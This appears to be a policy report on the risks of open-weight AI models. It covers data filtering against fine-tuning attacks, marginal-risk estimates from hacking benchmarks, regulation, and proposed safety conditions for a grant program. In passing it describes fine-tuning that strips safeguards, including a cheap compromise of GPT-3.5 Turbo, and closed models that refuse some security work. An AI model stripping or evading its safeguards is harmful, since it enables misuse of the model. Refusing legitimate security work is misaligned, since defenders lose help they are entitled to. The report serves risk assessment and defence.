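Safety training mostly teaches a model not to use knowledge it still has. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to prevent models from acquiring the knowledge at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on all of the text, and others only on what remained after a filter removed documents related to biological threats.

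The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for suspicious terms and passed more than 90% of the documents without further checks. A small AI classifier then read the rest and selected which to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the first stage had flagged, 8% to 10% of the total. The researchers measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

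They then attacked their own models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred training steps, whereas the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000.

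A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody supplies, for example through a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined such information with further training. The models tested were small, and the unfiltered one got only about half the test questions right, when guessing would get a quarter. A much more capable model might work out what the filter had removed. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because dangerous biology depends heavily on particular findings and protocols, whereas a model that can repair software has most of the skills needed to attack it.

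Still, filtering is cheap. The study's filter ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. At the October rental price:

*80 × 36 hours × $2.74 ≈ $7,900*

Filtering 15 trillion tokens at the same rate would cost about $215,000, which is small next to the $7.6 million that DeepSeek V3's final training run would cost today.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the tenfold improvement as evidence for filtering, but adds that researchers still lack a rigorous way to estimate how badly a model could behave after tampering. According to Tse and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes tamper-resistant training as promising but hard to make robust, and accepts that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk.

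### Marginal risk

Whether the benefits do outweigh the risk depends on what attackers can already do. Marginal risk is the amount by which a release raises or lowers a danger compared with the existing alternatives:

*Marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it*

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued early on for judging open models this way. Nobody can measure the risk from a model directly, but the simulated network attack offers a rough substitute. When Moonshot published K3, attackers could already download GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average. K3 therefore added:

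*17 − 11 = 6 steps*

The most capable American closed models averaged 28.5 steps. If K3 had matched them, it would have added:

*28.5 − 11 = 17.5 steps*

The difference on ExploitBench is even greater. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the target, while the best closed models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 tasks. A release at the frontier can give attackers an ability they couldn't previously download, whereas one well behind it mostly improves on what they already have.

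The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Defenders of open release might object that attackers can already use these public versions. With them, an attacker's ability today lies somewhere between GLM-5.2's level and the closed models' full ability, depending on how easily the attacker can get around the safeguards.

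The method also has a loophole, because small additions accumulate. Three releases that each added six steps would take open models from step 11 to step 29, past the best closed models of July, yet each developer could truthfully call its own contribution modest. Developers can also choose a comparison that makes their contribution look small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's leading closed model on practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. Other open models did about as well, so the release added little compared with them, but it would have added a great deal compared with having no open models. Tse and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers also review the total change periodically.

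### Dean Ball and his critics

The day after K3's launch, Dean Ball of OpenAI called open-weight models "effectively ungovernable" and said he was surprised that China had allowed the release of one this good. But he added that he "might be fine" with open weights at K3's level of marginal risk, Dellinger reports. That fits the test results, in which K3 improved on GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the best closed models.

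David Sacks replied that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. OpenAI would certainly benefit from that, but its employee could still be right about the risk despite his financial motive. OpenAI's position is also less simple than Sacks suggests. Later in July, it signed an industry letter on open weights that Anthropic didn't sign, according to Latent Space (2026).

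Nathan Lambert, who used to build the Allen Institute's Olmo models, answered Ball's argument more directly in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation*. He suspects that China's government follows the risks closely and doesn't yet consider them serious. He also believes that even Claude Mythos, one of the strongest closed models at hacking, would do relatively little damage if Anthropic published its weights, though he concedes that public evidence is very limited. He expects later models to be more dangerous.

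Lambert doesn't think a ban would help much. Developers in many countries can now train strong models, so a ban in one of them would only delay open models. Under an American ban, American defenders would have to use closed models that refuse some security work, while attackers elsewhere used open models that didn't. Companies with closed models now encounter each new danger several months before it appears in a model anyone can download. Lambert calls this gap "our natural buffer" and prefers to preserve it.

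Ball and Lambert disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Both can accept K3, and Lambert agrees that an open model alone at the frontier would pose serious risks. His position is awkward for the Sentient Foundation, which wants open models to catch up. If they do, as Sachi Kamiya predicts, the buffer provided by their lag will disappear.

The buffer also helps only if people use the time. AISI called the 4-to-7-month lag in cybersecurity a short window for defenders to prepare. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they call for much more investment in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

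Their argument is good whether or not governments restrict open weights, because restrictions may fail and closed models can also do harm. But resilience takes longer to build in some fields than in others. A software company can write a fix in days, even if many customers install it late. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so a lag of several months might be enough for software fixes but far too short for vaccines. A developer could therefore reasonably accept more risk in cybersecurity than in biology.

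### What open weights contribute to safety

Openness also helps the people who make AI safer. Outsiders can examine an open model for faults and check its maker's claims. AISI's own Model Transparency team does research that requires access to weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes its models, points out that researchers learned how shallow most safety training is only because they could study open weights.

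Security teams also benefit. The winners of a US government contest to find and repair software flaws fine-tuned a model for the task. A bank can run an open model on its own network without telling another company where its weaknesses are.

Closed models are not automatically safe. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. OpenAI could at least close an account used this way once it noticed, while the maker of an open model can't cut off people who have downloaded it. Cooperation between laboratories has also been fragile, as the break-up of September's safety compact showed.

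Many of these benefits don't require publishing the weights to everyone. A company can give them to selected researchers under contract, or give defenders early access to a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But somebody has to choose who gets access, and will probably include a large American bank but leave out a hospital in a poor country. Open release avoids this unfairness, but it gives attackers the same access.

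### Rules in the European Union, the United States and China

The European Union's AI Act relaxes some duties for open-source models, but not for those it classes as posing "systemic risk". Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not the weights are open. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act against these developers on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

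Few of Sentient's recipients could afford to train such a model. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. DeepSeek V3 took about a third of that:

*6 × 37 billion active weights × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴*

At October prices, a recipient would have to spend about $23 million on computing, more than half the program's budget, to cross the threshold with a similar model.

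A team that fine-tunes somebody else's model takes on the developer's duties only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the computing used to train the original. That threshold is a poor guide to danger, because removing safeguards takes very little computing. Under the guidelines, the open-source exemptions also don't cover models whose makers charge for access, so a model that used Sentient's OML payment system would probably not qualify.

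**United States.** In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to build the capacity to monitor them and act later if necessary. The Trump administration has since considered tougher measures against Chinese models. One would have put Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist, and another would have made American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models.

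These were still proposals in July, but either could affect American recipients who build on Chinese models, as Sentient's researchers did when they tested ROMA with GLM-4.6. Ball suggested that a ban was unnecessary because an official warning that Chinese models "may" contain backdoors would scare off regulated businesses. A warning without evidence would be a bad idea because it would make people less likely to believe a real one.

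**China.** President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI in July, the same week Moonshot launched K3. A national standards committee, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on safety rules, warn users of the risks and state which uses they prohibit. These are recommendations, so they wouldn't force a recipient to test a model before publishing it. A recipient that offered a chatbot to the Chinese public would have to follow the country's 2023 rules on generative AI services.

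For most projects the program is likely to support, the law requires little or no safety testing before release, so any such requirement would have to come from the foundation.

### Safety conditions for the program

In February, the Sentient Foundation listed "Championing Alignment & Safety" among its tasks and promised to establish standards for AGI. In its June announcement, it repeated that it promotes safety standards. But none of the four selection criteria in *Sentient基金会承诺投入4200万美元，推进开源通用人工智能发展* concerns safety, and neither that account nor The Next Web's mentions a test, review or limit on what recipients may release. The foundation may ask about safety in its application form or contracts. If it doesn't, it is missing the easiest opportunity to apply its own standard.

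It wouldn't need to burden everyone. Someone who fixes bugs in llama.cpp or collects recordings of a rare language shouldn't have to hire a biosecurity expert. The conditions could depend on the project:

| Project | Suitable condition |
|---|---|
| Maintaining shared software, ordinary datasets | Normal security practice |
| Fine-tuning an existing open model | Check that its safeguards still work and that it has gained no dangerous ability |
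| Training a general model near the open frontier | Filtered data, tests with safeguards removed, staged release |
| Models or datasets for biology and chemistry | Expert review before release, whatever the size |
| Agent frameworks that can run code or attack tools | Tests with a strong model attached |

Specialised biology tools deserve attention even when they are small. BISI reports that 23% of the best-performing ones have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards.

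Agent frameworks are easy to overlook because they contain no model. ROMA roughly tripled GLM-4.6's score on a difficult search test, so a framework could make a model much better at something dangerous after it had passed its safety tests. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever a developer changes a model's tools or agent abilities.

Thinking Machines has published a useful example of evaluation before release. It tested its Inkling models internally and gave four outside organisations early access. It also trained versions to comply with harmful requests, to see what the models could do without their safeguards. It found these versions no more dangerous than open models people could already download, so it published Inkling's weights. The company was judging its own product, but the outside testers make its conclusion more credible. It expects its approach to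 change as its models near the frontier.

Few startups could arrange all this alone. The foundation could pay for a shared testing service, which would cost much less than having each recipient build its own. Based on AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, ten attempts at the simulated network attack would cost about $460 in computing, though experts would first have to build the simulated network.

Staged release is practical too. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A recipient could do the same if it were willing to stop when a test went badly.

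The program's one-component rule helps here, because a recipient could publish its software and tests while keeping a risky model on its own servers. But the foundation also judges applicants on how open their work will be, so an applicant who planned to hold back the weights might lose to a less careful one. The foundation could prevent this by not marking applicants down for delaying a release for a documented safety reason.

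The foundation would also have to amend its promise to place no limits on a grantee's future work. A safety condition is useless after release because neither the foundation nor the developer can recall the weights. The simplest solution would be to withhold part of the award until the recipient has completed the agreed tests and an independent reviewer has approved the release.
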